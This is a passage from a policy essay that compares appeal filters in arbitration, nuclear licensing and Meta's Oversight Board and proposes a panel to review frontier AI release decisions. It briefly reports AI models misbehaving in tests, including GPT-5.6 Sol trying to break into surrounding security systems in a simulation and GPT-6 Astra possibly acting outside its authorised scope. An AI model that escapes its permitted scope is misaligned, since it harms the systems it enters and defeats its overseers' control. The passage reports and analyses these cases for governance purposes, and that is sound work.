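The strictness of rule 52.7 is easier to defend because two judges have already considered the dispute by that stage. The people in the invented case have had no independent hearing. In this respect, the "second review" of a release decision is much more like a first appeal, for which English courts don't require the case to have any wider importance.

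### Appeals from private arbitration

In arbitration, the two sides agree to be bound by a private tribunal's decision, called an award. English courts allow a limited appeal against an award under section 69 of the Arbitration Act 1996.

Suppose the hospital group's contract requires arbitration in London. The group claims $3 million for the loss of the model, and the tribunal rejects the claim because a clause lets the company withdraw the model on "reasonable safety grounds". The group thinks the tribunal misunderstood the clause.

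The group first has to check whether it still has a right to appeal. The parties can exclude section 69 in their contract. They automatically exclude it if they agree that the tribunal need not give reasons, and usually also if they choose the rules of a big arbitration institution, such as the International Chamber of Commerce. If the group still has the right, it must use any appeal process within the arbitration and then apply to the court, normally within 28 days of the award. It needs either the company's agreement or the court's permission, and the judge usually decides on permission without a hearing.

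The judge can give permission only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The answer to the legal question will substantially affect the rights of at least one party.
2. The tribunal was asked to decide that question.
3. On the facts that the tribunal found, its answer is either obviously wrong or, if the question is one of general public importance, at least open to serious doubt.
4. It is just and proper for the court to decide the question, even though the parties agreed to arbitrate.

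The $3 million should satisfy the first condition. The second prevents the group from raising a new argument after its old one has failed. The third requires it to accept the tribunal's findings of fact. If the tribunal found that the model broke into the replica once in 40 attempts, the group can't dispute that figure and can argue only about what "reasonable safety grounds" means.

If the two sides wrote the clause for this contract, the group must show that the tribunal was obviously wrong. If the company uses the clause with thousands of customers, the group can fairly argue that the question is one of general public importance. If the judge agrees, the group needs to show only that the tribunal's decision is open to serious doubt. Even then, the judge can refuse the appeal under the fourth condition.

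Only a party to the arbitration can appeal under section 69. If the tribunal had ordered the company to give the hospital group its model back, the water utility could not have appealed, however dangerous the order was.

The ordinary permission test for a first appeal is lower, which the law firm Slaughter and May attributes to a policy of limiting the courts' role in arbitration. The committee that drafted the Act intended only a "very narrow route of appeal", according to *In Defence of Section 69 of the English Arbitration Act* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2010). Judges have followed that intention. In one case, Judge Hegarty called the provisions "of a highly restrictive nature" and dismissed the application (*Appeals on a Point of Law in the English Courts Further Restrictions*, Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2012).

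Getting permission doesn't mean the appeal will succeed. Akin Gump's *English Court Considers Rare Section 69 'Appeal on Point of Law'* (2025) covers a dispute between the carmaker Aston Martin Lagonda and an independent distributor, Aston Martin MENA, over an exclusive distribution agreement. The case had passed the "obviously wrong" test, but the Law Gazette notes that this did not make the court more willing to interfere. Mr Justice Bright thought the tribunal was in a better position to judge the commercial background.

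Under section 68 of the Act, a party can challenge an award because of a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, such as the tribunal refusing to hear one side. The parties can't exclude that right in their contract, though they can agree to give up the right to appeal over the tribunal's legal mistakes.

### The Nema

The "obviously wrong" test comes from a 1979 dispute about a ship, the *Nema*. Its owners had chartered it out for seven voyages from Sorel, in Quebec, but a strike closed the port. The charterers said the ship had to sail to Sorel and wait there at the owners' expense. The owners said the delay had freed them from making any more voyages that season. Both sides wanted an answer by the end of September, so they went to an experienced London arbitrator, who ruled for the owners.

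The charterers appealed. A High Court judge reversed the award, the Court of Appeal restored it, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, agreed with the Court of Appeal in *Pioneer Shipping Ltd v B.T.P. Tioxide Ltd (Nema)* (1981). The House of Lords ruled nearly two years after the date by which the parties had wanted their answer.

The House of Lords once heard an appeal from an arbitrator's award because the judges of the Commercial Court disagreed about when to allow such appeals under an Act of 1979. Lord Diplock wrote that if ever a case should have ended with the arbitrator's award, it was this one, but the Lords used it to lay down guidelines for allowing appeals.

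The House of Lords distinguished one-off contracts from standard terms. The parties had started from a standard form for a single voyage but, as Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *The Nema* (1981) explains, had to change it heavily to cover seven. Lord Diplock thought it almost inconceivable that anyone would use the resulting terms again. He saw no reason to assume that a judge would understand the parties' intentions in such a contract better than an arbitrator they had chosen for his knowledge of the trade. The Court of Appeal had said more bluntly that the arbitrator was "just as likely to be right as the judge". A judge should therefore permit an appeal over a one-off contract only if reading the award, without hearing argument from the parties, showed that the arbitrator was obviously wrong.

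Appeals about standard contract terms needed a lower threshold because shipping, insurance and commodity markets depend on a common understanding of those terms. Lord Diplock would allow an appeal if the answer would make commercial law significantly clearer and there was a strong initial case that the arbitrator had been wrong. But if a standard term applied to a one-off event, judges should use the stricter approach.

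Parties kept trying to appeal. In *Antaios Compania Naviera SA v Salen Rederierna AB* (1985), another dispute about a hired ship, the House of Lords held that the judge had correctly refused permission to appeal, because the arbitrators were plainly right. It also held that he should not have let the losing side appeal against his refusal. If such appeals were allowed, arguments about permission could take as long as the appeals that the filter was meant to prevent.

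Parliament put a version of the guidelines into the 1996 Act. Arbitration Law Monthly's *Error of law* summarises the present test similarly: the arbitrators' decision must be "obviously wrong" on a one-off issue, or open to "serious doubt" on an issue of general public importance. Serious doubt is easier to show than a strong initial case. In 2002 the Court of Appeal said in *The Northern Pioneer* that the Act had made permission to appeal slightly easier to get than it was under Lord Diplock's guidelines.

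### Why finality justifies a narrow filter

The parties to an arbitration have agreed to accept some mistakes. When they signed the contract, neither knew which of them a mistake would favour, and both expected to gain from a quick, private decision by someone who knew their trade. If the tribunal misreads a clause that nobody else will use, the loser pays the winner too much, but the mistake does little other harm. A court that stepped in to help the loser would deprive the winner of the finality both had bargained for.

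Other traders who use the same clause have not agreed to accept the tribunal's reading of it, so the test for allowing an appeal is easier to meet when the ruling affects them. But this protects only their interest in knowing what the law is. In a dispute over a dangerous model, outsiders may care less about what the contract means than about whether the tribunal judged the danger correctly. That is a question of fact, which cannot be appealed under section 69.

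Some senior judges think the filter is too narrow even for commercial disputes. Lord Thomas, then the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, argued in a 2016 lecture that too few appeals reach the courts for commercial law to develop properly. This is a problem because private tribunals can keep answering an unsettled question differently and in secret. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, later recommended keeping section 69 as it was, and the Arbitration Act 2025 left the test in place.

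### Nuclear licensing decisions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a broader filter for appeals from contested hearings, such as those on whether a company should get a reactor licence. These hearings are separate from the petitions described earlier, which anyone can file. An official or a small licensing board hears the case first, and the losing party can ask the commission to review the decision.

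The text in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *Review of decisions and actions of a presiding officer*, gives the commissioners discretion to take a case. They consider whether it raises a substantial question about any of the following:

- **Fact:** a finding of material fact is clearly erroneous, or conflicts with a finding on the same fact in another case.
- **Precedent:** a necessary legal conclusion has no governing precedent, or departs from established law.
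- **Importance:** the case raises a substantial and important question of law, policy or discretion.
- **Procedure:** an error in the proceedings was prejudicial, meaning that it unfairly harmed a party's case.
- **Public interest:** the commissioners see some other reason in the public interest to hear the case.

A party can rely on a factual mistake alone, which is unusual. Conflicting findings of fact also count, so if one board accepts an estimate of the earthquake risk on a particular fault and another rejects it, the commission can decide which is right. The departure ground usually concerns rules, but regulators of dangerous technology often disagree about measurements.

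The commission accepts either a departure from precedent or an unprecedented legal conclusion as a reason for review. A ground limited to departures would be of little use in a new field because there would be hardly any precedent to depart from.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used its powers of review to settle a safety threshold. In 2001 it took up a licensing board's ruling on a proposed nuclear waste store in Utah, near a training range for fighter jets. The ruling concerned how unlikely a crash had to be before the store's design could ignore it, and the commission confirmed a limit of one in a million per year. The board took several more years to resolve the factual question of whether the risk at that site was above or below the limit.

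The filter is wider probably because the commission is responsible for reactor safety, the licensing boards work for it, and the people who live near a reactor have not agreed to accept a board's mistakes. It also has far fewer cases to choose from than a supreme court.

The filter is still narrow in practice. The commission has interpreted "clearly erroneous" to mean that a finding is implausible in light of the whole record. A petition can't rely on a point that the party could have raised earlier but didn't. The party has 25 days to file it and can use at most 30 pages. If the commissioners don't act within 120 days, the petition fails automatically unless they extend the time. The decision stays in force meanwhile unless they suspend it. If a panel reviewing AI releases copied the automatic refusal, it could leave a dangerous model on the market because it hadn't had time to read the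 petition.

Two other provisions partly make up for this. The commissioners can take up a decision on their own initiative within 120 days, so review does not depend entirely on a party pursuing it. They can also step in before the board has finished if one of its rulings threatens a party with immediate, serious and irreparable harm that a later review could not undo.

### Meta's Oversight Board

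Meta's Oversight Board has the most extreme mismatch between the number of appeals it receives and the time it has to hear them. It reviews decisions to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or leave them up. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals, including eight referred by Meta, a third more than the year before. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), the board issued 65 decisions that year, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. The ratio is approximate because a decision can come in a later year than the appeal and can cover several posts. The board chose a larger share of appeals in its first selection, in 2020, when it picked six cases from more than 20,000.

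The Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) emphasises the importance ground. The board looks for cases that:

- raise important issues that could set a precedent for Meta's rules and how the company enforces them;
- matter to public debate;
- affect a substantial number of people;
- add to the variety of regions and languages.

The board also has seven priorities: elections and civic space, crises and conflicts, gender, hate speech against marginalised groups, governments' use of the platforms, fair treatment of users, and automated enforcement. Members review the criteria each year. *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026), written by one of the board's co-chairs, particularly emphasises AI and young people for 2026 but doesn't present them as formal grounds for choosing a case.

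An early chart of the criteria, in a background document hosted by the Internet Governance Forum, groups them under difficulty and significance. A case is difficult if people strongly disagree about it or Meta's rules are unclear. Its significance depends on its severity, its scale and its value to public discussion. A case is severe if leaving the post up or taking it down could have serious consequences for people's voice, safety, privacy or dignity. None of the English, German or US Supreme Court tests makes the severity of harm a separate criterion.

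When the board selects a case, Meta looks at its decision again and sometimes corrects an ordinary mistake by reversing it. The board can then issue a summary decision, which analyses the original mistake without a full review. Of the board's 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, 32 were full reviews and 2 were expedited decisions for urgent situations. In a recent example from the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta restored, with a warning screen, an educational anatomy video it had removed from Instagram after the board raised the case. A panel for AI decisions might similarly prompt a company that had not looked closely at its own evidence to correct a mistake, without spending 30 days on each case.

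But the company will reconsider only the cases that the panel picks. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes between users and platforms in the EU, doesn't select cases by importance, so its results give an idea of how many mistakes such a filter leaves uncorrected. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It accepts those that fall within its remit and contain enough information, and more than half did. Where it could look at the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. This isn't an estimate of how often platforms are wrong overall, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, but it suggests that many of the appeals the Oversight Board turns away are justified. A panel for frontier AI would receive far fewer requests but could not check them all as easily, since a reviewer can read a post in minutes but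 may need weeks for a safety case.

The board's entry conditions can also exclude people before anyone considers how important their case is. According to the Oversight Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a user must have an active account and a final decision from Meta to appeal. Disabling an account is one of the harshest penalties Meta can impose, but a user whose account is disabled can't appeal through it. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the board's first review of how Meta disables accounts, which it took on only in the second half of 2025.

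### The tests compared

The entries show what an applicant can rely on to get a hearing. Several of the tests also leave the decision-makers some discretion.

| Test | Importance | Departure | Factual error | Procedural error | Gravity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, Rule 10 | Yes | Yes, on an important question | Rarely | Only an extreme departure from normal procedure | Not listed |
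| UK Supreme Court | Yes, for a point of law | Only if it raises such a point | No | Only if it raises such a point | Not by itself |
| English second appeals, CPR 52.7 | Yes, with a real prospect of success | Yes, if the decision clearly conflicts with binding authority | Hardly ever | Yes, if the first appeal was unfair | Exceptionally, in support of a legal argument |
| German Code of Civil Procedure, section 543 | Yes | Yes, to keep decisions uniform | Not by itself | Yes, for a breach of basic procedural rights | Only through serious effects on the public |
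| Arbitration Act 1996, section 69 | Yes, if the award is open to serious doubt | Only if it makes the award wrong enough in law | No | No; section 68 covers it | No; a substantial effect on a party's rights is required but not sufficient |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 10 CFR 2.341(b)(4) | Yes | Yes, and also where no precedent exists | Yes, if clear or in conflict with another finding | Yes, if prejudicial | Through the public interest |
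| Oversight Board | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Through the priority on treating users fairly | Yes, in the early criteria; now mainly through priorities such as crises |

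## Choosing which AI decisions to review

None of these tests would suit an AI panel without changes, so the filter below combines parts of several. No existing body uses it. It takes the importance ground from the supreme courts, the attention to severity from the Oversight Board's early criteria, and the grounds for factual and procedural errors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A request has to meet only one of the four grounds.

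| Ground | What the applicant must show | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | A mistake could cause severe harm that nobody can undo, or the same question will keep coming up and affect many people | The applicant has lost a lot of money |
| Departure | The decision conflicts with an earlier decision or a published rule, and the reasons don't explain why | A different result on different facts |
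| Serious factual doubt | A specific error, or new evidence, that could well change the decision | General distrust of the company's tests |
| Procedural failure | The decision-maker skipped a step, never saw important evidence or had a conflict of interest, and this could have changed the result | A slip in the paperwork |

The panel has five days, a short request and a one-page decision record. At this stage it should ask only whether the applicant has an arguable case on one of the grounds.

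### Importance

Importance depends on four things: severity, reach, reversibility and likely recurrence.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if the first decision were wrong. The panel should consider mistakes in both directions, because withdrawing a useful model can hurt people too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose that threshold to concentrate on the worst risks, but it's too high for choosing which decisions to review. An attack on a water supply that killed 300 people would fall below it. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case set their threshold at $1 billion or 100 deaths, which would be a better starting point.

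Reach is the number of people outside the dispute whom the decision affects. In the invented case, they include the hospital group's patients and everyone who drinks the utility's water.

The panel can judge reversibility by asking what would become permanent in another month. Keeping a hosted model off sale for that long costs money, but thousands of people can copy published weights in less than a month.

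Recurrence is the chance that the same question will come up again soon, at this company or another. For example, every developer has to decide, for every model, how many failed attacks it needs to see before it can call the model safe.

An AI panel could combine the four factors by giving applicants two ways to show that a case is important. A case is important if a mistake could cause severe harm that a later ruling can't undo, whether or not anything like it will happen again. It is also important if the question is likely to recur and affects many people, even if the harm each time is moderate. Scoring each factor and adding up the points would count rarity against a unique catastrophe. Oregon's highest court avoids this problem by accepting that an issue can matter to the public even if it seldom arises.

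The dispute over the withdrawn model qualifies on both grounds, since the model could get into a water utility's systems again and other developers will get conflicting test results. A customer's complaint about a company's limit on requests per minute would not qualify on either ground.

### Departure

The panel can look for a departure in four steps:

1. **Find the earlier decision or published rule.** The applicant names it and gives its date.
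2. **Test whether the facts match.** The panel compares what the models can do, who can use them and with which tools, and which safeguards are in place.
3. **Identify the difference.** The panel states what the decision-maker did this time that it didn't do before, or the reverse.
4. **Check whether the reasons justify the difference.** Only the reasons the decision-maker had at the time count, and they must explain this particular difference.

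The invented company released its previous model after 60 failed attacks and the new one after 30. Its reason for the lower number was that its monitoring had improved. That reason is relevant, but the record doesn't show how much the monitoring reduces the risk, so the researchers have an arguable case at the fourth step.

Two real decisions from 2026 are harder. Anthropic changed the rule itself, and OpenAI released a model for which there was no earlier equivalent.

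### When the company changes the rule

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage in which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

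The earlier rule is easy to find because Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy on its website. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates but lists none for version 3.0, a complete rewrite.

The second step causes trouble because there is no model to compare. If Anthropic later releases a model that complies with the new policy, a panel that looks only at the current rule will find no conflict. The panel could wait for a release that the old policy might have stopped and compare it with both versions, but by then it may be impossible to tell what the old policy would have required. Version 3.0 also replaced the fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a more flexible requirement for a strong argument that the risk is low. The panel should therefore be willing to directly review an amendment that removes a commitment to stop, because it settles later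 release decisions in advance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations, so the change from the earlier version is smaller than a complete end to pausing. Both situations involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

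Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model with inadequate safeguards, and a competitor two months behind also has inadequate safeguards. Neither commitment applies, so Anthropic can go ahead. But if it relies heavily on the argument that its competitors are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the risk report.

Anthropic says it made the change because a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". A reviewer would ask why the company didn't keep the commitment and add an exception for when it does. OpenAI's framework has such an exception, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it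 has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the other developer. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed something similar. This weakens the claim that the old promise was unconditional, but it also makes it less clear why Anthropic had to remove the promise.

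The panel should accept this case for review, and reviewers would then disagree about its merits. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic staff had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, which is very different from making it depend on what other companies do. But Anthropic always described the policy as a living document, and Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new version requires a public risk report every three to six months and, in some cases, an outside review of that report.

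### When there is no earlier decision

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that it was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework reserves that level for capabilities that risk creating a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent", so the first model to reach that level has, almost by definition, no earlier equivalent.

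The closest earlier decisions are about models at the High level, one step below Critical. In February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. When it first warned about Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it compared its approach with how it had handled the High threshold for biology in June 2025. These decisions don't match a Critical case well, because a Critical model could make new kinds of attack possible, while a High model makes existing kinds easier. The framework requires the main safeguards for a High model before release, but for a Critical model it requires safeguards during development as well.

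However, for a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's published framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

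OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused some training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and was safe enough to release. It relied on the existing framework for that decision and did not mention a revised one.

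Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on what "specified" means. The 1 September post describes the safeguards that a model like Astra needs against malicious users and against the model acting on its own. OpenAI could argue that this description is the specification. A critic could answer that a list of what OpenAI built for one model is not a standard, because that model could not fail it.

The published results also leave out the score at which OpenAI would have held Astra back. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These are big improvements on a less dangerous model, but they don't show whether OpenAI would still have released Astra, with the same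 other safeguards, if it had refused only 80 percent of the jailbreak requests.

The panel should admit this case on the importance ground even if it doubts that OpenAI departed from anything. A mistake could cause severe and irreversible harm, and other developers will soon face the same decision. Under its own filter, the nuclear regulator can similarly review a legal conclusion that has no precedent. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls it "chilling" that Google alone decided where its risk threshold lay, whether a model had crossed it and what to do about it. OpenAI also decided these things alone for Astra. A ruling would give the next company an outside decision to compare with its own.

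Reviewers could disagree about whether a release should wait until the panel has examined the standard. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber features and that the public version may block legitimate work by mistake. Some reviewers would see this as a reason to let the release go ahead while the panel examined the standard, but others would want the panel to finish that work first.

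### How long a precedent lasts

A panel should treat an earlier decision as precedent if the evidence behind it would still support the new decision. If the panel required the same model, it might never find a precedent, because an AI company may replace a model within months. OpenAI uses a similar test internally. Its framework requires it to reassess an existing model if new conditions, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights, mean that the old reports no longer reasonably apply. But a smaller model derived from one below the High level ordinarily needs no extra safeguards. Under the panel's test, a decision about a hosted model may be good precedent for next year's model if the two have similar abilities and safeguards, but it is weak precedent for publishing the same model's weights.

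The rules change quickly too. After version 3.0, Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between 2 April and 8 July, so a company could start preparing a release under one version and announce it under another. The panel should normally apply the version in force on the day of the decision. If the company has weakened the relevant part in the previous 12 months, the panel should also look at the older text and expect the company to explain the change. Otherwise a company could avoid the departure ground by amending its policy the week before a release.

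This works only if companies keep old versions of their safety frameworks and explain what they changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell unjustified weakening from sensible adaptation.

A company may also have more than one set of rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. If the two differ, the panel should hold the company to the stricter one unless the company had said in advance which would apply.

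The biggest problem with relying on precedent is that it penalises companies for making clear promises. In the comparison of 12 frameworks, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and nobody can show that a company broke such a promise. California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a company to promise less.

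A panel can reduce this problem by using other companies' rules as evidence of what is feasible. Suppose three developers run 100 attacks before releasing a model with network tools, and a fourth, which has published no rule, runs 30. The fourth developer hasn't departed from a precedent of its own, but the comparison would help an applicant argue that the developer's evidence was too weak.

### Factual doubt

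Suppose a developer tests a model on a replica of a power company's network. The model fails every time, and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. Later, an outside researcher notices from the published settings that the testers forgot to switch on the tools that customers have.

The departure ground would not cover this case, because the developer applied its usual rule and reached the result the rule required for a model that can't break in. The importance ground might not cover it either, because the bad test hides the danger that would have made the case important. The panel would see an apparently harmless model, a well-known question and no unusual risk. The filter therefore needs a separate ground for serious factual doubt.

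The applicant must identify a specific error and explain how it could change the decision. "The company ran too few tests" is too vague, but "30 failures can't rule out a success rate above the company's own limit of 5 percent" is enough. An applicant who can't see the test settings should be able to ask a specific question, such as whether the model could use tools, and the panel can get the answer from the company within five days.

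New evidence should also be grounds for review. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A later test can therefore cast serious doubt on a developer's decision even if the developer was careful. For example, OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations in Astra's system card on 22 September, 19 days after the release. If the new version of a test gave a much worse result than the one OpenAI had relied on, an applicant could use the difference to ask for a review, though the update alone doesn't show that the release was a mistake.

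### Procedural failure

The importance and departure grounds can also miss a decision made by someone who never received the right information. For example, a tester might find a problem that her manager leaves out of the summary, and the chief executive might then approve the release. The decision would look consistent with earlier ones, and the evidence in the file would support it.

The panel can't rely on companies' own procedures to define this ground. OpenAI's framework has an internal Safety Advisory Group review the evidence and recommend what to do. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it, so a chief executive who bypassed the group would not necessarily break any rule. More recently, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

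An AI panel would need its own minimum requirements for company decisions. Somebody must take responsibility for the decision and write down the reasons before it takes effect. The people who ran the tests must be able to get their results to that person, and the record must include a response to any serious objection. If a company fails to meet one of these requirements, the applicant should also have to show that the failure could have affected the decision. This should not apply if the company kept no record, because the applicant would then have no way to show what went wrong.

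Companies often lack the internal checks that would catch procedural failures first. Seven of the 12 developers in the comparison scored zero for involving internal auditors in their risk management. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. An applicant could use a finding from that review to show a procedural failure.

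### Applying the filter to the cases of 2026

| Decision | Result | Reason | Where reviewers could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Admit on all four grounds | The order affected hundreds of millions of people and could be repeated. Commerce appeared to abandon its earlier advice on remote access. Other models matched the results in the Amazon report. Anthropic received no evidence in writing. | Whether Commerce had good secret evidence about who was using Mythos, and whether to continue once it had lifted the order |
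| Limited rollout of GPT-5.6 | Admit for importance and procedural failure | Nobody took clear responsibility for choosing the customers, and the government could make the same request before every launch. | Whether a voluntary limit is a government decision at all, and whether a few weeks' delay is worth a hearing |
| Timing of OpenAI's notice to Australia | Admit for importance, but only to settle when a company must send a provisional warning | Agents will get into other systems, and no later ruling can give the affected organisation its time back. | Whether the parliamentary hearing was enough, and how much of the delay OpenAI needed to check the facts |
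| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Refuse for now | OpenAI can still release the model, and holding it back was consistent with its rules. Nobody has identified an error in the tests. | Whether OpenAI's short public explanation is a procedural failure, and how much defenders lose by waiting |

The refusal is the hardest case to decide. OpenAI gave almost no details about why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a reviewer who cares most about published reasons might want to accept the case. But OpenAI has taken responsibility for the decision and explained in general terms that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. With GPT-5.6, by contrast, the company and the government each left open the possibility that the other had chosen the customers.

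Refusing one request for review should not prevent a better one later. A researcher who had evidence that GPT-6 Astra also strayed outside its authorised scope could challenge OpenAI's decision to keep selling that model. This would be a stronger case because customers are already using the model.

### When a hearing is worth its cost

The panel may have more eligible cases than it can hear. One way to choose is to compare the loss that a hearing is likely to prevent with what the hearing would cost. The panel would admit a case if:

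**p × L × r > cost of the hearing + cost of the delay**

Here p is the chance that the first decision is wrong, L is the loss that correcting it would avoid, and r is the chance that the review corrects a wrong decision in time.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer is about to release a model, and a mistake would cause $2 billion of avoidable losses. The panel spots 80 percent of mistakes, and three-quarters of its orders come early enough to help, so r is 0.6. The hearing costs $2 million, and holding the release for a month costs $40 million.

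- If p is 0.05, the expected benefit is 0.05 × $2 billion × 0.6 = $60 million. That is more than the $42 million cost, so the panel admits the case.
- If p is 0.02, the expected benefit is 0.02 × $2 billion × 0.6 = $24 million, so the panel refuses.

A review breaks even when the chance of error is 3.5 percent. Most of the cost comes from the delay, so the panel could hear much weaker cases if it left the decision in force during the review. The only cost would then be the $2 million hearing, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.3 percent, even after cutting r to 0.3 because more orders would come too late.

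Nobody can measure p, the chance of a mistake, well enough to rely on this calculation. Reasonable experts could easily disagree about whether it is 2 or 5 percent. Even a record of how 100 similar decisions turned out might not settle the disagreement, because the expected number of mistakes would be two at the lower rate and five at the higher one, and luck could easily account for the difference. No such record exists for frontier AI, and the lack of a stable scientific consensus that Ziosi and colleagues describe makes it hard to agree on which past decisions were mistakes.

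The loss is even less certain. If p could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent and L anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion, the expected benefit ranges from $1.2 million to $1.2 billion. The $42 million cost is well inside that range, so the formula could support either answer.

Applicants would also have a reason to exaggerate the possible loss. If they can persuade the panel that $200 billion is at stake, the break-even chance of error falls to about 1 in 2,900, and hardly any decision has a chance of error that low. The panel should therefore require a plausible account of how the harm would happen before it estimates the loss.

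A low r can mislead the panel in the opposite direction. Once a developer has published a model's weights, r is close to zero, and under the formula the panel should refuse the case however serious the danger. Before publication, r depends largely on whether the panel orders a hold. The panel should estimate r assuming it will act quickly, because otherwise its own slowness becomes a reason to refuse the most urgent cases.

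The formula also omits the chance that the panel overturns a good decision. Suppose that would cost $500 million, and the panel does it in 5 percent of the cases where the developer was right. With p at 0.05, the expected harm is 0.95 × 0.05 × $500 million, or about $24 million. Subtracting this from the $60 million benefit leaves $36 million, and the panel should refuse a case it would otherwise have admitted.

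The formula also leaves out the value of a ruling to anyone else. In the Australian case, a review could no longer shorten the delay, so r is zero, and therefore the expected benefit is too. The only reason to hear the case is to guide companies the next time, which the importance ground covers.

A panel should use the test to rank cases and to identify those clearly not worth hearing. It could calculate the break-even chance of error and ask its technical staff whether they can rule out a chance that high. In the example, they would have to be more than 96.5 percent confident that the developer was right. If they aren't, and the applicant has met one of the four grounds, the panel should hear the case.

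### What happens to six wrong decisions

Even with a good filter, review can correct only some mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers and governments make 60 release and incident decisions in a year and 6 are wrong.

| Stage | Wrong decisions left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong decisions | 6 | |
| Someone asks for a review | 4 | 2 |
| The request passes the filter | 3 | 1 |
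| The panel detects the mistake 80 percent of the time | 2.4 on average | 0.6 on average |

On average, the panel corrects 2.4 of the 6 wrong decisions, or 40 percent. In any one year, it has about an even chance of correcting all three wrong decisions it hears. This assumes that every correction comes in time. If only three-quarters do, as in the cost example, the average falls to 1.8.

Of the 3.6 missed mistakes, 2 never reach the panel because nobody challenges them. One might be a decision to dismiss odd network traffic that nobody outside the company knows about. Changing the filter would not catch these two. If somebody had challenged them and they had passed the filter at the same rate as the others, the panel would have corrected 3.6 wrong decisions instead of 2.4.

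The filter rejects one more request that challenges a wrong decision. Perhaps a customer suspected that a company had tested the wrong version of a model but couldn't identify a specific error because the company had redacted the settings. A looser filter would admit this request, along with many weaker ones. If the panel had to hear ten sound decisions to find this wrong one, the 11 extra hearings would cost $462 million at $42 million each. With r at 0.6, hearing this one would save $1.2 billion on average if $2 billion were at stake, but only $120 million if $200 million were. Whether the filter is too strict therefore depends on the size of the potential loss, which is the number the panel knows least about.

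The remaining 0.6 are wrong decisions that the panel hears but upholds, perhaps because its staff ran the wrong test or its members didn't understand the results. Catching every mistake in the cases it hears would raise the average from 2.4 to 3, a smaller gain than getting people to challenge the other two decisions.

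## Who hears the case and what they can order

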